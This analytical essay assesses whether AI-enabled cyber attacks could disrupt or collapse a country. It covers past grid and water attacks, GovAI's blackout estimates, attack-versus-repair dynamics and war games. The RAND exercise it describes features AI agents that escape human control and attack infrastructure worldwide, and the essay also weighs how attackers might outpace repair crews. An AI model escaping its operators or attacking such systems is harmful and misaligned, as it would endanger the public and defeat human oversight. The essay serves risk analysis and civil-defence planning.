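The United States gained more from a shorter outage. Caracas briefly lost power on 3 January 2026 as American forces flew in to seize President Nicolás Maduro. Bahrami and colleagues treat this as a cyber operation and credit it with good timing and predictability, though one success doesn't prove that the United States could repeat it. Special forces still had to capture Maduro, and the attackers wanted paralysis only for the length of the raid.

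The attack on Poland's energy system on 29 December 2025 had a harsher aim and almost no effect. CERT Polska, the national computer emergency team, reported that hackers had attacked at least 30 wind and solar farms, a manufacturing company, and a plant that supplies heat to almost half a million customers. The farms lost contact with the grid operator but kept generating, and the heating stayed on. CERT Polska thought the purpose was purely destructive and compared the attack to arson. The hackers, whom investigators linked to Russia, struck in freezing weather and made no demands. If they had succeeded, homes would have gone cold, but the Polish government would have had no terms to consider and would have faced a dispute over which Russian agency was responsible.

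### Computers, phones and fuel

NotPetya, the costliest cyber attack on record, did most of its damage in offices. Russian military hackers released it in Ukraine in June 2017. It cost more than $10 billion worldwide, according to BlueDot Impact, which runs AI safety courses. BlueDot Impact also writes that the attack halted Maersk, which handles about a fifth of the world's shipping capacity, for a week. Maersk's chairman gave a milder account in 2018, saying that staff had reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 computers in ten days and that working by hand had kept the fall in volume to about 20 percent.

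NotPetya's ransom demand was a disguise, and paying it could not bring back the victims' data. Because the victims had no way to end the harm, the attack was not coercion by Schelling's test.

The cyber attack that affected the most people may be the one on Kyivstar, Ukraine's biggest mobile operator, in December 2023. About 24 million subscribers lost phone and internet service, some for several days, and air-raid sirens failed in some places. Ukraine's security service blamed Sandworm and said the hackers had wiped thousands of servers. If the average subscriber lost two days of service, the total was nearly 50 million person-days, hundreds of times more than in any blackout hackers have caused. Kyivstar restored most services within about a week, and the attack did not change the course of the war.

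Criminals have had more success than states in getting what they demanded. In May 2021 a ransomware gang attacked Colonial Pipeline, which carries roughly 45 percent of the fuel used on the US East Coast, according to the Washington Free Beacon's *A Cyberattack That Will Live in Infamy*. The company shut the pipeline, mainly because it didn't know how far the intruders had got, and reopened it about six days later. Thousands of petrol stations ran dry, partly because of panic buying. Colonial paid the $4.4 million ransom within about a day. The gang then said that it wanted money and had not meant to create problems for society.

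Colonial's decision fits Mueller's inequality. Paying cost far less than holding out, and the gang had a business reason to keep its word, since victims would stop paying a gang that broke it. A state demanding territory offers its target much worse terms. Criminal demands can also fail when the target is a government. In 2022 the Conti gang disabled Costa Rica's tax and customs systems for weeks, demanded up to $20 million, and said it meant to overthrow the government. The president declared a national emergency and refused to pay, and the government survived.

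### Britain and the United States in the summer of 2026

Late in July 2026, ten days after Iran acknowledged American attacks on its power infrastructure, water operators in Minnesota began finding pumps and sensors unresponsive. The city of Braham, with about 1,700 residents, took its treatment plant offline and drew on its water tower. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. spy agencies suspect Iran launched cyberattack on Minnesota water facilities* (2026) reports that the plant was running again within about 90 minutes. *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front* (McLaughlin, 2026) reports that the city held its annual Pie Day a few days later.

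The worst case was in Clayton County, Georgia, where a water authority serves 300,000 people near Atlanta. Attackers locked out the operators and shut down a pumping station, and the drop in pressure raised the risk of contamination. Officials told residents to boil their water, and crews restored service within hours, according to Al Habtoor Research Centre's *Iran's Water Signal*. Small Wars Journal's *Mapping Iran's Cyberattack on American Water Infrastructure* (2026) reports that the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, rated this attack "medium" in severity and every other one lower.

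Victim counts differ because they measure different things. The CSIS list that Small Wars Journal reproduces adds up to 55 attacks in nine states, 36 of them in Minnesota. The US cybersecurity agency CISA later said hackers had targeted more than 100 water systems in July (Kovacs 2026, *CISA*). A system could be targeted without losing water. Minnesota officials counted a community as "impacted" once they had confirmed malicious activity in its equipment (Fortune 2026). The United States has more than 150,000 water and wastewater systems, so even the higher count is fewer than one in a thousand.

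People who defend such equipment still found the number alarming. Rob Lee, who heads the industrial security firm Dragos, told McLaughlin that he couldn't recall operations being affected at so many targets at once.

US intelligence agencies thought Iran was probably responsible, but the government had not officially said so by late August. CyberAv3ngers, a group that analysts link to Iran's Revolutionary Guards, claimed the attacks as a warning to the United States to back down. In CSIS's *The Cyberattacks on the U.S Water Sector and the Iran Question*, Nikita Shah argues that the group mainly wanted to spread fear and targeted whatever weakly protected systems it could find. She also doubts that Iran's leaders ordered the attacks, because the war had damaged their communications and split the regime. If she is right, the US government could not have assumed that a concession to Iran would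 stop the hackers.

Small Wars Journal offers two other explanations, that Iran held back on purpose or that it did about as much as it could. The effects would look much the same in both cases. The attackers' known methods support the second explanation, since they relied on default passwords and equipment that utilities had left open to the internet. But an attacker with better access would have had good reason not to use it on Braham.

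Around the same time, hackers shut down a British power plant for four days. The energy minister, Michael Shanks, called it a "small-scale energy generator" and did not name it, according to Help Net Security's *Suspected Iran-linked attack knocked UK power plant offline for days* (2026). A government source called the plant "less than a rounding error compared to grid capacity", according to Ynet's *Iranian hackers shut UK power plant for four days*, which also reports that the hackers' aim is unclear and may have been to show what they could do. The plant was down far longer than the Ukrainian substations were in 2015, but no customer lost power.

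Iran's longest disruption of an American target came in March, when hackers whom the US Justice Department ties to Iran's intelligence ministry disrupted the computers of Stryker, a large maker of medical equipment, for two to three weeks. In November the US homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, told Congress that Iranian attacks had "historically been localized and caused minimal damage", according to Report's *US warns of increased Iranian cyberattacks on critical infrastructure* (2026). Much wider failures hit Microsoft's services, banks and air travel that month, but officials blamed them on maintenance and technical changes, according to Hindustan Times' *Iran-linked cyberattacks have targeted US energy, water and financial systems*.

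This record covers only attacks that somebody chose to carry out. In *US grid grows more vulnerable to cyberattacks* (McDonnell, 2026), Alexander Fitzsimmons, a US energy official, said that hackers had not breached the American grid on a large scale but had probably entered some operators' office networks and were waiting. The mildness of past attacks is therefore better evidence about the capabilities of Russia, which has fought an all-out war against Ukraine since 2022, than about those of China.

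### Where attackers have used AI

Investigators have established AI use in some attacks on utilities, but not in any that cut off a public service. The clearest case is an intrusion at a Mexican water and drainage company. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* reports that an unknown attacker used models from Anthropic and OpenAI for core parts of a campaign against Mexican government bodies between December 2025 and February 2026. The attacker got into the company's office network in January but failed to reach the systems that run the equipment, according to Cybersecurity Help's *Hackers target Mexican water utility in AI-driven campaign*.

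In August 2026, US agencies also warned that hackers were aiming AI-generated code at a common type of industrial controller used in water, energy and chemical plants. NSA (2026) described the activity as "targeted reconnaissance and capability development", which is preparation rather than disruption. In Axios' *AI is supercharging hacks of everyday utilities* (2026), experts said AI mainly saves attackers the time they used to spend learning how specialised equipment works.

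AI use in the July water attacks is only suspected, and logging in with a default password hardly requires it. The Center for AI Safety treats the British plant as another suspected case, but the evidence there is inferred. Markus Mueller of the security firm Nozomi Networks has "medium confidence" that the same attackers hit both countries, and nobody outside the investigation knows what kind of plant or equipment was involved. In Poland, CERT Polska suspected that an AI model had helped write the destructive program that hackers used on the manufacturing company, but not the one meant for the heating plant. There is no public evidence that AI was used in the Caracas blackout. The Ukrainian blackouts, NotPetya and the Colonial Pipeline attack all happened before AI agents could do such work.

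AI has had a clearer effect on the number of attacks. Taiwanese researchers found that Chinese state-backed hackers who use AI now launch more than twice as many attacks as before, according to the Center for AI Safety. Twice as many small attacks could exhaust a defender's staff, but each attack wouldn't necessarily do more harm.

### A hundred million people for a week

*Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?*, a paper from the British research organisation GovAI, counts a blackout as an economic catastrophe if it causes $100 billion of damage. It estimates that an attacker would have to cut off around 100 million people for roughly a week to cause that much damage, which would be about 10,000 times more disruptive than any cyber attack on a grid so far.

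Simple arithmetic supports the claim. A blackout affecting 100 million people for seven days would amount to 700 million person-days without power. The 2015 attack in Ukraine cut power to 230,000 customers for up to six hours, or at most 57,500 customer-days. The ratio between the two is about 12,000, but this compares people with customers. At about 2.5 people per customer, the Ukrainian outage comes to at most about 144,000 person-days, and the ratio falls to about 4,900. If the average customer lost power for three hours rather than six, the ratio would be about 9,700.

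| Blackout | People affected | Duration | Person-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine, 2015 (cyber attack) | about 575,000 | up to 6 hours | up to 144,000 |
| Kyiv, 2016 (cyber attack) | about 600,000 | 75 minutes | about 31,000 |
| Northern United States, 2003 (accident) | about 40 million | about a day, as a rough average | about 40 million |
| GovAI's scenario | about 100 million | about a week | 700 million |

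The 2003 blackout also provides a check on GovAI's cost figures, which work out at $143 per person-day. Official estimates put the blackout's cost to the United States at $4 billion to $10 billion, or about $100 to $250 per person-day. Person-days are a crude unit, because a week without power for one million people counts the same as a day for seven million. Hospitals and water companies keep some fuel and water in reserve, so the first day does less harm than the seventh.

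Older estimates are higher. In 2015, Lloyd's of London published a scenario in which hackers black out 15 US states and Washington, D.C., leaving 93 million people without power. Losses came to $243 billion in the main version and, according to Insurance Journal, could reach a trillion dollars in the extreme one. The Council on Foreign Relations calls the scenario plausible, but Lloyd's was estimating what such an attack would cost insurers, not whether anyone could carry it out.

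A state might prefer a smaller attack. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) models an attacker who wants the option of blacking out part of the American grid in a crisis. In one scenario, about a million customers lose power, more than four times as many as in the 2015 attack on Ukraine's grid. The attacker wants to cause billions in losses and damage public confidence without making American retaliation certain.

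### Hundreds of targets at once

GovAI looked at two ways attackers could cause its $100 billion blackout. They could physically damage important equipment, or start a blackout that spread across the grid and then keep the power from coming back. GovAI found no single technical problem that, once solved, would make either attack possible. Lacking the capacity to run many different kinds of work against dozens to hundreds of targets together appears to be enough to stop an attacker, even if every other constraint eased.

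The difficulty grows quickly with the number of targets. If an attacker had a 95 percent chance of success at each of 50 sites, and the outcomes were independent, it would have about an 8 percent chance of succeeding at all 50. An attacker could prepare more sites than it needed, but each extra site adds another company that might notice the intrusion and warn the others.

The July water attacks reached about as many places as GovAI has in mind, but they did not need much coordination. The attackers repeatedly used the same sort of weakness. The operators recovered separately, mostly within hours, and nobody kept the pumps from restarting. A lasting regional blackout would require attackers to understand many different systems, time their work so that the failures added up, and outpace repair crews everywhere at once.

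This constraint is mostly a shortage of skilled labour, which Sulmeyer expects AI agents to relieve. GovAI's finding is therefore less reassuring than it seems, because the shortage protects the grid only until somebody can run enough capable agents.

### Why GovAI doubts the threshold

Some AI developers commit to stronger safeguards once a model could help cause a given level of harm. OpenAI's framework, for instance, covers harms of hundreds of billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths and serious injuries. GovAI thinks a $100 billion grid attack would be a poor trigger for such safeguards, at least for costly measures aimed at this scenario alone.

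GovAI's reasoning depends on who the attacker is. An AI good enough to let a low-skilled group black out 100 million people would probably already pose more serious risks in other fields, so developers would need strong safeguards before it reached the grid threshold. The strongest states may already be able to cause such a blackout. Cheaper attacks might not change their behaviour much, because outside active conflict the fear of retaliation or escalation holds them back. GovAI prefers a threshold of $10 billion, since attacks of that size appear qualitatively easier. If costs rise in proportion to the size of the blackout, $10 billion would still mean 10 million people without power for a week, several hundred times the Ukrainian blackout of 2015.

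The argument about low-skilled groups is persuasive. The argument about states is weaker because it applies only "outside active conflict", and war is the case that matters most here. In a war over Taiwan, fear of retaliation would restrain China less, and AI that halved the effort of a large attack could change what its commanders thought possible. Fear of retaliation would also not restrain AI agents that had escaped their operators. Neither objection makes $100 billion a better trigger than $10 billion, but both are reasons to watch how much AI helps the strongest states as well as the weakest attackers.

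### A hundred billion dollars in the American economy

The United States produces a little over $30 trillion of goods and services a year. A loss of $100 billion is a third of one percent of that, or about 29 hours of output. The blacked-out region would suffer severely, because its hundred million people produce roughly $170 billion in a week and would lose more than half of it. But some 240 million other Americans would still have power, and the federal government would still have money, an army and working utilities to draw on. The country could still help itself, so the damage would fall well short of collapse.

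Even the trillion-dollar loss in Lloyd's estimate would be about 3 percent of a year's American output, a little more than the economy shrank in 2009. In the Great Depression, output fell by more than a quarter between 1929 and 1933, and the United States still held elections and obeyed the winners. A proportional loss today would be nearly $8 trillion a year. At GovAI's implied cost per person-day, a blackout of the entire country would have to last more than five months to do that much damage. Long before then, people would be dying for lack of pumped water and refrigerated medicine, and lost output would no longer be a sensible measure of the harm.

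## Whether damage could outrun repair

A blackout grows deadlier as reserves of water, fuel and food run out. Repairs also get harder, because crews need food, working phones and diesel for their trucks. Cutting off all of a country's services for one night would probably do less harm than keeping a third of them out for three months. To cause a collapse, an attacker would therefore have to break things faster than people could repair them until the reserves ran out.

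The extent of a blackout is a poor guide to how long repair will take. On 28 April 2025 Spain and Portugal lost all their electricity in about 90 seconds, according to Digital Substation, but Spain had it back in 16 hours and Portugal in 12. Hurricane Maria also shut down Puerto Rico's entire grid in September 2017, and some residents waited 328 days for power, nearly 500 times as long as Spain's outage lasted.

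### Three accidental outages

ENTSO-E (2026), the association of European grid operators, traced the Iberian blackout to several interacting faults, including poor voltage control. Power stations disconnected automatically but did not need rebuilding. Operators restarted a few stations without outside power and built small working networks around them. Power Peak Digest reports that the first attempts failed and some lines tripped repeatedly. Even so, within about three hours Spain had eight of these networks running and had partly reconnected to the rest of Europe. Press reports linked about eight deaths to the blackout, from causes such as generator fumes and failed breathing equipment. There was no serious disorder.

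The Texas blackout of February 2021 lasted longer and came during a severe freeze. Millions of people lost power and water for days, according to Community Impact's *Texas Department of State Health Services increases death toll from winter storm* (2022). Texans queued for water and burned furniture, but they did not riot. The state eventually counted 246 deaths. Insurance Journal (2022) reports that 161 people died of cold, 25 of existing illnesses that worsened when, for example, they lost dialysis or oxygen, and 19 of carbon monoxide poisoning. Others died on icy roads and might have died even without the blackout. The true toll may be much higher. When the official count stood at 151, BuzzFeed estimated that the actual number was four or five times as high, or roughly 600 to 750 people (Texas Tribune, 2022).

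Puerto Rico's blackout after Hurricane María was the longest in American history. *Energy, Poverty, and Health in Climate Change* puts the average time without power at 84 days, which comes to about 277 million person-days for 3.3 million people. That is two-fifths of the person-days in GovAI's $100 billion scenario, spread over a thirtieth as many people. A month after the storm, only 9 of 68 hospitals had power again, according to *Changes in Migration and Mortality Among Patients With Kidney Failure*. Guerra Velázquez (2022), in *Hurricane María and Public Health in Puerto Rico*, describes a large children's hospital whose generators ran out of diesel several times a week.

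Puerto Rico's government at first counted 64 deaths from Hurricane Maria. In *Differential and persistent risk of excess mortality from Hurricane Maria*, Santos-Burgoa, Sandberg and colleagues (2018) compared actual deaths with the number expected without the storm and estimated 2,975 extra deaths by the end of February 2018, or about one resident in 1,100. The estimate falls to 1,191 if it doesn't account for the many people who left, because a larger population would have had more deaths anyway. A Harvard household survey produced a higher estimate of 4,645, but with a very wide margin of error. PreventionWeb's *Study estimates a prolonged increase in death rate in Puerto Rico* gives the rise in the death rate as somewhere from 11 to 114 percent.

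All these estimates cover the whole disaster, including floods, blocked roads and closed clinics, so they are a better guide to what happens when power, water, transport and medicine fail together than to what a blackout alone would do.

About 130,000 people, 4 percent of the population, moved to the US mainland. Puerto Ricans did not riot during the blackout. In July 2019 mass protests forced out the governor after a corruption scandal and leaked messages that included a joke about corpses in the island's overcrowded morgue. The government kept working throughout, and the change of governor followed the constitution. Puerto Rico suffered a long disaster without collapsing, but it had the support of a rich country that was not under attack.

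### The ratio of attack speed to recovery speed

Bahrami and colleagues propose comparing the velocity of attack, Va, with the velocity of recovery, Vr. They expect AI to raise Va to machine speed while recovery stays slow, because people have to inspect equipment, override it by hand and wait for replacements. When Va exceeds Vr, unrepaired damage accumulates, and the victim enters what they call "a state of permanent degradation". They argue that if an attack kept a grid down for weeks, the people who rely on it could not tell it from one destroyed by bombs. They hope the ratio of the two speeds will let planners compare cyber attacks with bombing, taking Va from tests of AI models and Vr from data on how well infrastructure recovers.

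The idea is useful, but nobody can yet calculate the ratio. Bahrami and colleagues give no units or figures for either speed, and the tests don't show how many substations a model could disable in a day. Bahrami and colleagues warn that one success may reflect favourable conditions and that the tests tend to understate what well-equipped agents can do, so an estimate of Va could be too high or too low. Vr is no easier to estimate. They acknowledge that nobody has tested how quickly a region recovers while new faults keep appearing.

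A ratio also leaves out the scale of the damage. If an attacker disables 20 sites a day and crews repair 15, the ratio is the same as if the attacker disables 200 and crews repair 150, but the backlog grows by 5 sites a day in the first case and 50 in the second. "Permanent" is too strong a word, since the backlog starts to shrink when the attack stops, unless the attacker has wrecked equipment that takes years to replace.

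### An invented example

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that an attacker disables 20 pumping stations and substations a day and that crews can restore 15. The backlog grows by five a day and reaches 150 after 30 days. If the attacker then stops, the crews clear it in ten days. If they could have restored 25 a day from the start, no backlog would have formed.

A large first attack matters mainly if more attacks follow. Suppose the attacker disables 300 sites on the first night and repair crews restore 25 a day. If the attacker does not strike again, the crews finish in 12 days. If the attacker keeps disabling 20 sites a day, the crews gain only five a day and need 60 days.

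Spare parts, manual operation and outside help all change these figures.

| Change to the example | Sites losing service each day | Sites crews can restore each day | Out of service after 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 15 | 150 |
| More crews from the start | 20 | 25 | 0 |
| Outside crews arrive after day 10 | 20 | 15, then 25 | 0, after a peak of 50 |
| Staff run 8 of the 20 by hand | 12 | 15 | 0, with 150 running by hand |
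| More crews, but 2 of the 20 each need a new transformer, and the country has 40 spares | 20 | 25, while spares last | 20 |

In the last row, the spares run out on day 20. The 20 sites that go dark after that could stay dark for 18 months or more, however many crews are available. An attack that destroys heavy equipment is therefore much more dangerous than one that scrambles software, and once the damage is physical, a stock of spares helps more than extra staff. Ukraine's stock of spares helped it through its first winter of missile attacks.

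Manual operation keeps the water running while engineers clean the computers, but it takes many people. A site that needs one person on duty around the clock needs about five to cover every shift, so 150 sites would occupy about 750 people. Kyiv's crews operated manually in 2016, but a company that has let those skills lapse can't rebuild them in the first week of a crisis.

Outside help depends on nearby areas being undamaged. American power companies lend one another crews after storms, an arrangement known as mutual assistance. *2017 Hurricane Season* (2019), a report by the congressional audit office GAO, explains why this worked badly in Puerto Rico after the 2017 hurricanes. Crews and materials took longer to arrive because Puerto Rico is an island. The local utility, about $9 billion in debt, had also stopped clearing trees from around its lines. Some members of Congress blamed the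 utility and the island's government for not asking for help sooner, according to ENR's *Puerto Rico Grid Restoration Plagued by Historic Problems, New Challenges*. How fast a grid recovers therefore depends partly on the utility's finances and management before an attack. Puerto Rico's grid remains fragile, and in April 2025 the whole island lost power again for almost two days.

### Whether blackouts cause unrest

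An attacker might hope that a blackout would turn people against their government or each other, so that society broke down faster than it would from the physical damage alone. Johansmeyer (2025), who works in reinsurance and had often heard clients ask about riots, examined this fear in *Lights Out*. No cyber attack has caused a blackout on the scale his clients feared, so he compared the 2015 attack on Ukraine with two much larger accidental outages.

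During the 2003 blackout, which affected about 50 million people in the United States and Canada, New Yorkers held parties on their doorsteps and restaurants sold off food before it spoiled. In late August 2021, Hurricane Ida cut power to more than a million households in Louisiana, and nearly half of them were still without it a week later. More than 80 people died. The state was already worn down by the pandemic and another major hurricane a year before, but there was no civil unrest.

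The well-known exception is the 1977 New York blackout, which lasted 25 hours and affected 9 million people. Looting and arson may have caused up to 80 percent of the economic damage. A similar blackout in 1965 had passed peacefully. Johansmeyer thinks grievances that New Yorkers already had in 1977 explain the difference, and he knows of no comparable riot after a blackout since. He counts only 22 cases of unrest after disasters worldwide since 1970. Earlier studies counted 176 and 225, which he considers overstated.

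He gives strong evidence against the idea that blackouts alone make people riot. It is weaker evidence about collapse, since a society can also fail without riots, as its people leave or die and nobody keeps the pumps running. Almost all the blackouts he studied were short, and in all the long ones help came from places that still had power. He also doubts that an outage caused by a cyberattack would last a week or more, because the damage hackers do tends to be local and easy to reverse. That is a fair reading of the record up to 2025, but it assumes that the hackers would not attack again.

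Johansmeyer mainly criticizes the scenario in Lloyd's *Business Blackout* (2015), which researchers at the University of Cambridge wrote for the insurance market. In it, hackers wreck 50 generators and cut power to 93 million people. Power returns to half the area within three days, but reaching 90 percent takes two weeks, or four in an extreme version with 100 wrecked generators. People die in nursing homes, backup generators fail in hospitals, and looting breaks out as food and water run low. By the second week, many people stay indoors after dark. The researchers called the scenario improbable.

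Johansmeyer objects to the $243 billion cost in the Lloyd's scenario because the 2003 blackout did less than $10 billion of damage, and he can't see how doubling the number of people affected could multiply that by more than 24. Part of the difference is that the average outage in the scenario lasts 3.78 days, which makes about six times as many person-days as in 2003, and that the $243 billion covers lost output over five years. Each person-day still costs about four times as much as in 2003. He is probably right that the figure is high, though it is hard to judge from a single short blackout how costs rise in the second week.

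The scenario involves a single attack, and the estimated recovery time of two to four weeks assumes that Va drops to zero after the first day.

### Storms and attackers

The main reason to doubt that storms are a good guide is that a hurricane moves on, whereas an attacker can wait until crews have reconnected a substation and then disable it again, as Allied bombers returned to Leuna. An attacker can also strike during a heat wave or cold spell, or target the repair work itself. Johansmeyer describes a failed Russian operation in April 2022 that used software designed to hinder the restoration of service and might have cut power to 2 million Ukrainians. He saw this as a notable escalation but didn't expect such an outage to last as long as Ida's.

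An attacker can also slow repairs by making operators unsure which equipment is safe to run, so real faults at some sites might keep many more healthy sites offline. Engineers can see which lines a storm has brought down, but in the Lloyd's scenario, utilities keep undamaged generators switched off because they don't know what destroyed the others. Parts of New York stay dark for up to two weeks as a result. Bahrami and colleagues add that an AI could make each fault look different, leaving operators unable to tell a worn part from sabotage. Such caution would be reasonable, since a cyber attack physically destroyed a 27-ton generator in a 2007 US government test that they cite.

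The counterargument is that software can't reach repair crews or pumps that aren't connected to a network. Ukrainian crews have worked for years under missile and drone attacks, which can kill them as well as break what they have repaired. Hackers can also break repaired equipment, but they can rarely kill the crews.

Disconnection also shrinks the list of targets. Suppose the attacker in the invented example can reach 600 sites, and crews restore each one with its controls cut off from outside networks. At 20 sites a day, the attacker runs out of targets after 30 days. The crews, restoring 15 a day, finish the remaining 150 in another ten days, so the crisis lasts 40 days. Faster agents that disabled all 600 sites on the first day would still leave the crews 40 days of work, but people would suffer far more because the outages would all come at once.

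This reply works better for some services than for others. A town can run its waterworks in isolation with a few trained staff. A regional grid is much harder to run this way because operators have to match supply and demand across hundreds of sites, and without networks they need telephones to do it. In the Lloyd's scenario, mobile networks start to fail within hours as batteries and generator fuel run out. An attacker could also slow the crews indirectly, for instance by disrupting the payment systems at the petrol stations they use.

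Damage could plausibly outrun repair for weeks in a country with few spares and few people able to work by hand. To keep it ahead for a year, an attacker would probably have to destroy heavy equipment on a wide scale or attack the neighbours who would otherwise help. George Franco, a retired US special forces officer, points out in Small Wars Journal's *The Gathering AI Storm and Challenge to Stability* (2026) that the United States has always relied on its size, sending crews from untouched regions to damaged ones. An AI-enabled attack could hit many regions at once, and each would need its crews at home. In the example, that would keep repairs at 15 a day.

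### Speeding up recovery

Most civil-defence proposals aim to help people endure an outage, but a few would shorten it. Franco wants operators of essential services to prepare procedures that work without computers or the internet. He suggests that a key failure in the Colonial Pipeline attack may have been not having adequate plans for shutting down and restarting by hand. He also recommends local stocks of fuel, which would help keep repair crews moving and homes warm.

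Andrew Faulhaber, in CSIS's *How the U.S. Can Survive a Large-Scale AI Cyberattack*, focuses on who directs the response. The US cybersecurity agency CISA coordinates the civilian response but lacks clear authority to direct other parts of the government. He proposes a physical operations centre where officials could meet if networks failed and manage the work of rebuilding them. That might speed recovery considerably if the bottleneck were deciding where to send scarce crews, but it wouldn't increase the supply of transformers.

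This kind of preparation can be fairly cheap. GAO found that when Maria struck, the US Army Corps of Engineers had no contract in place to begin repairing the grid immediately. Emergency officials had not planned for the federal government to lead such a repair.

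## How strategists reach their judgements

No strategist has seen a large AI-enabled attack on a whole country. Some have reasoned from history, mainly the bombing of cities. GovAI worked out what an attacker would need to black out much of the United States. Others have run exercises, surveyed experts or interviewed former officials. Their answers range from a port that closes for a few days to the equivalent of several nuclear bombs. Much of that range arises because the organisers asked people to imagine different attacks.

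### Robot Insurgency at RAND

Smith and colleagues ran the Robot Insurgency exercise four times over two months, beginning in spring 2025. In each two-hour session, 11 to 14 people played the US president's senior security advisers. About a third of the 50 players were current or former officials, and the rest were analysts from RAND and other research organisations. Only the fourth group was made up entirely of current or former officials.

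In the game's opening turn, a cyber attack has hit driverless cars, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. Other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible. The players' advice depended heavily on whom they suspected. If China had done it, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to prevent Chinese action in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists had done it, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If an AI had escaped human control, they wanted China's immediate help to lock down networks. A wrong guess could be disastrous, because a president can't mobilise against China while asking for its close cooperation.

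A week later in the story, the players learn that AI agents carried out the attack. The agents have spread through computer systems worldwide and are taking control of factories. They have no known motives and do not communicate. Players in every session wanted to strike back but were unsure how. Their ideas ranged from isolating one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics over a wide area. Players also wanted to understand the agents' psychology so that somebody could try to bargain with them.

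Nobody in the scenario makes a demand, so it excluded coercion from the start. The designers did not write in a collapse, but they came close by having the agents undermine economies, armed forces and society everywhere at once. Players concluded that essential services might be hard to restore, which follows almost directly from that premise. Smith and colleagues emphasised the loss of control because the potential harm is so large, though they thought it unclear how control would be lost. The exercise is not evidence that such an attack is likely.

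The exercise is better evidence of how a government might behave. Uncertainty about further attacks pushed the players towards more aggressive responses, including disruptive ones. They wanted to shut down vulnerable systems before the agents reached them, but they doubted that the government could do this selectively, and they could not estimate the harm to the economy. A government might therefore add to the damage, much as Colonial's managers closed their own pipeline because they didn't know how far the intruders had got. This could happen whether the attacker was a state, a gang or an AI. But the players had only two hours and nothing at stake, and a real president might be more careful or more frightened.

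### Red Kraken at CSIS

On 21 July 2026 CSIS held an exercise with a more conventional enemy, China. CSIS's *Red Kraken*, by Benjamin Jensen and Emily Harding, describes the exercise. A bipartisan group from two US House committees played Washington, and an AI agent, also called Red Kraken, played Beijing. The agent had learned from Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations.

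The game begins in summer 2027 with a Chinese military exercise that in effect quarantines Taiwan. Beijing wants to move against the island while delaying American forces and putting domestic political pressure on the US government. Each side spreads a limited number of tokens over ten targets and wins a target by having three more tokens there than its opponent. Five of the targets are ports, freight rail, airports, roads and the monitoring of shipping. The other five involve information and AI, such as stolen passwords, false sensor readings and the software that plans cargo movements.

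Red Kraken first disrupted the West Coast ports for roughly three to five days, while trains and planes kept running. After the American players strengthened the main transport hubs, the AI attacked the ports again, along with the logistics software and IT companies that connect shippers with the government. In the last move, it targeted the data that AI systems use to forecast demand and schedule cargo, so that American planners would work from false information.

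Jensen and Harding call this a theory of cyber coercion, in which success depends less on permanent damage than on the time Beijing gains. Much of what they describe is closer to paralysis than to coercion. An attacker that delays a fleet benefits even if Washington concedes nothing, and ambiguous intentions make it hard for Washington to know what it could concede. Only the political pressure at home fits Schelling's idea of coercion well. In 2018 Jensen, with Valeriano and Maness, found that cyber operations rarely win concessions. The game doesn't contradict that finding, because delaying a fleet is different from winning a concession.

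The designers had given Beijing the aim of delay, so the AI's restraint is little evidence of how restrained China would be. None of the ten targets was a power station, a waterworks, a hospital or a bank, so the AI could hardly have caused a collapse. The three to five days also reflect assumptions about ports, since tokens don't measure how quickly dockworkers can clear a backlog. The AI tended to switch to whatever the Americans had left exposed, which is realistic, but the rules encouraged this by letting it respond to defences already in place.

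Because Red Kraken was trained on past operations, it might also imitate a Chinese planner well in the first week of a crisis but fail to anticipate a losing commander who tried something new. Its training material also included CSIS's own publications on cyber strategy, so some of its moves may reflect what its makers already believed. Jensen and Harding recommend deeper exercises that vary factors such as warning time and the risk of escalation. They also want Congress to fund more AI-driven games and to work with think tanks like their own.

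### The Delphi study of 272 experts

In a Delphi study, experts answer anonymously over several rounds and see one another's answers and reasons before revising their own. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 272 experts from 37 countries took part between September and November 2025, and 214 completed all three rounds. Each expert rated only the risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people judged each of the 24 risks.

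For each risk, an expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely each level was over the next five years. The top three levels included these thresholds, alongside others for things like privacy and democracy:

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million |
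| Severe | up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion |
| Catastrophic | more than 1 million deaths | more than $100 billion |

The researchers originally set the financial threshold for a catastrophe at $10 billion but raised it after a trial because some risks already cost more than that every year. The change left a gap in the scale, so an expert who expected a $50 billion loss had no level to put it in.

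On average, the panel estimated a 21 percent chance (margin of error about 15 to 27 percent) that cyber attacks, weapons and mass harm involving AI would have a catastrophic outcome by late 2030 if governments and companies did nothing new. The estimate was 12 percent if they took practical, cost-effective precautions. When all the experts chose their three greatest concerns from the full list, 27 percent picked this risk, more than picked any other.

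The 21 percent covers biological and autonomous weapons as well as cyber attacks, so it is not the probability that a cyber attack will ruin a country. Those weapons could kill a million people without a cyber attack. An outcome could also qualify on cost alone. The week-long blackout of 100 million people that GovAI describes would just about reach the financial threshold but leave the United States far from collapse. Even a million deaths would be about 0.3 percent of Americans. Beth Daponte estimated that Iraq lost roughly twice that share of its population after the 1991 bombing, and Iraq did not collapse.

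The figure can still serve as a rough ceiling. The collapse of a large country would surely count as catastrophic, so an expert who answered consistently would give collapse by cyber attack a lower probability than the category as a whole, and probably a much lower one. But the figure covers only harm from people who use AI as a weapon. The researchers classed harm that could equally come from misuse, misaligned AI or accident as "dangerous capabilities", to which the panel gave 21.5 percent. A military AI agent that escaped its operators could fit either category, so adding the two figures would count some disasters twice.

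The estimates also depend on who answered. The experts specialise in AI risk but have no track record in forecasting, and people who volunteer for such a survey may worry more than their colleagues. Forecasting tournaments have produced estimates of 0.01 to 0.35 percent for a catastrophe by 2030, at least 60 times lower than the experts' estimate. However, one of those tournaments counted only events that killed about 800 million people. Nobody has asked both groups about the same definition of catastrophe, so it is unclear how much of the gap comes from the different thresholds and how much from the different respondents. Other studies have found that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than the best forecasters do.

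The researchers did not ask panel members what an attacker would want, so a member who imagined a state holding a grid hostage could have given the same number as one who imagined a cult trying to end the world.

### Seven interviews about one attack

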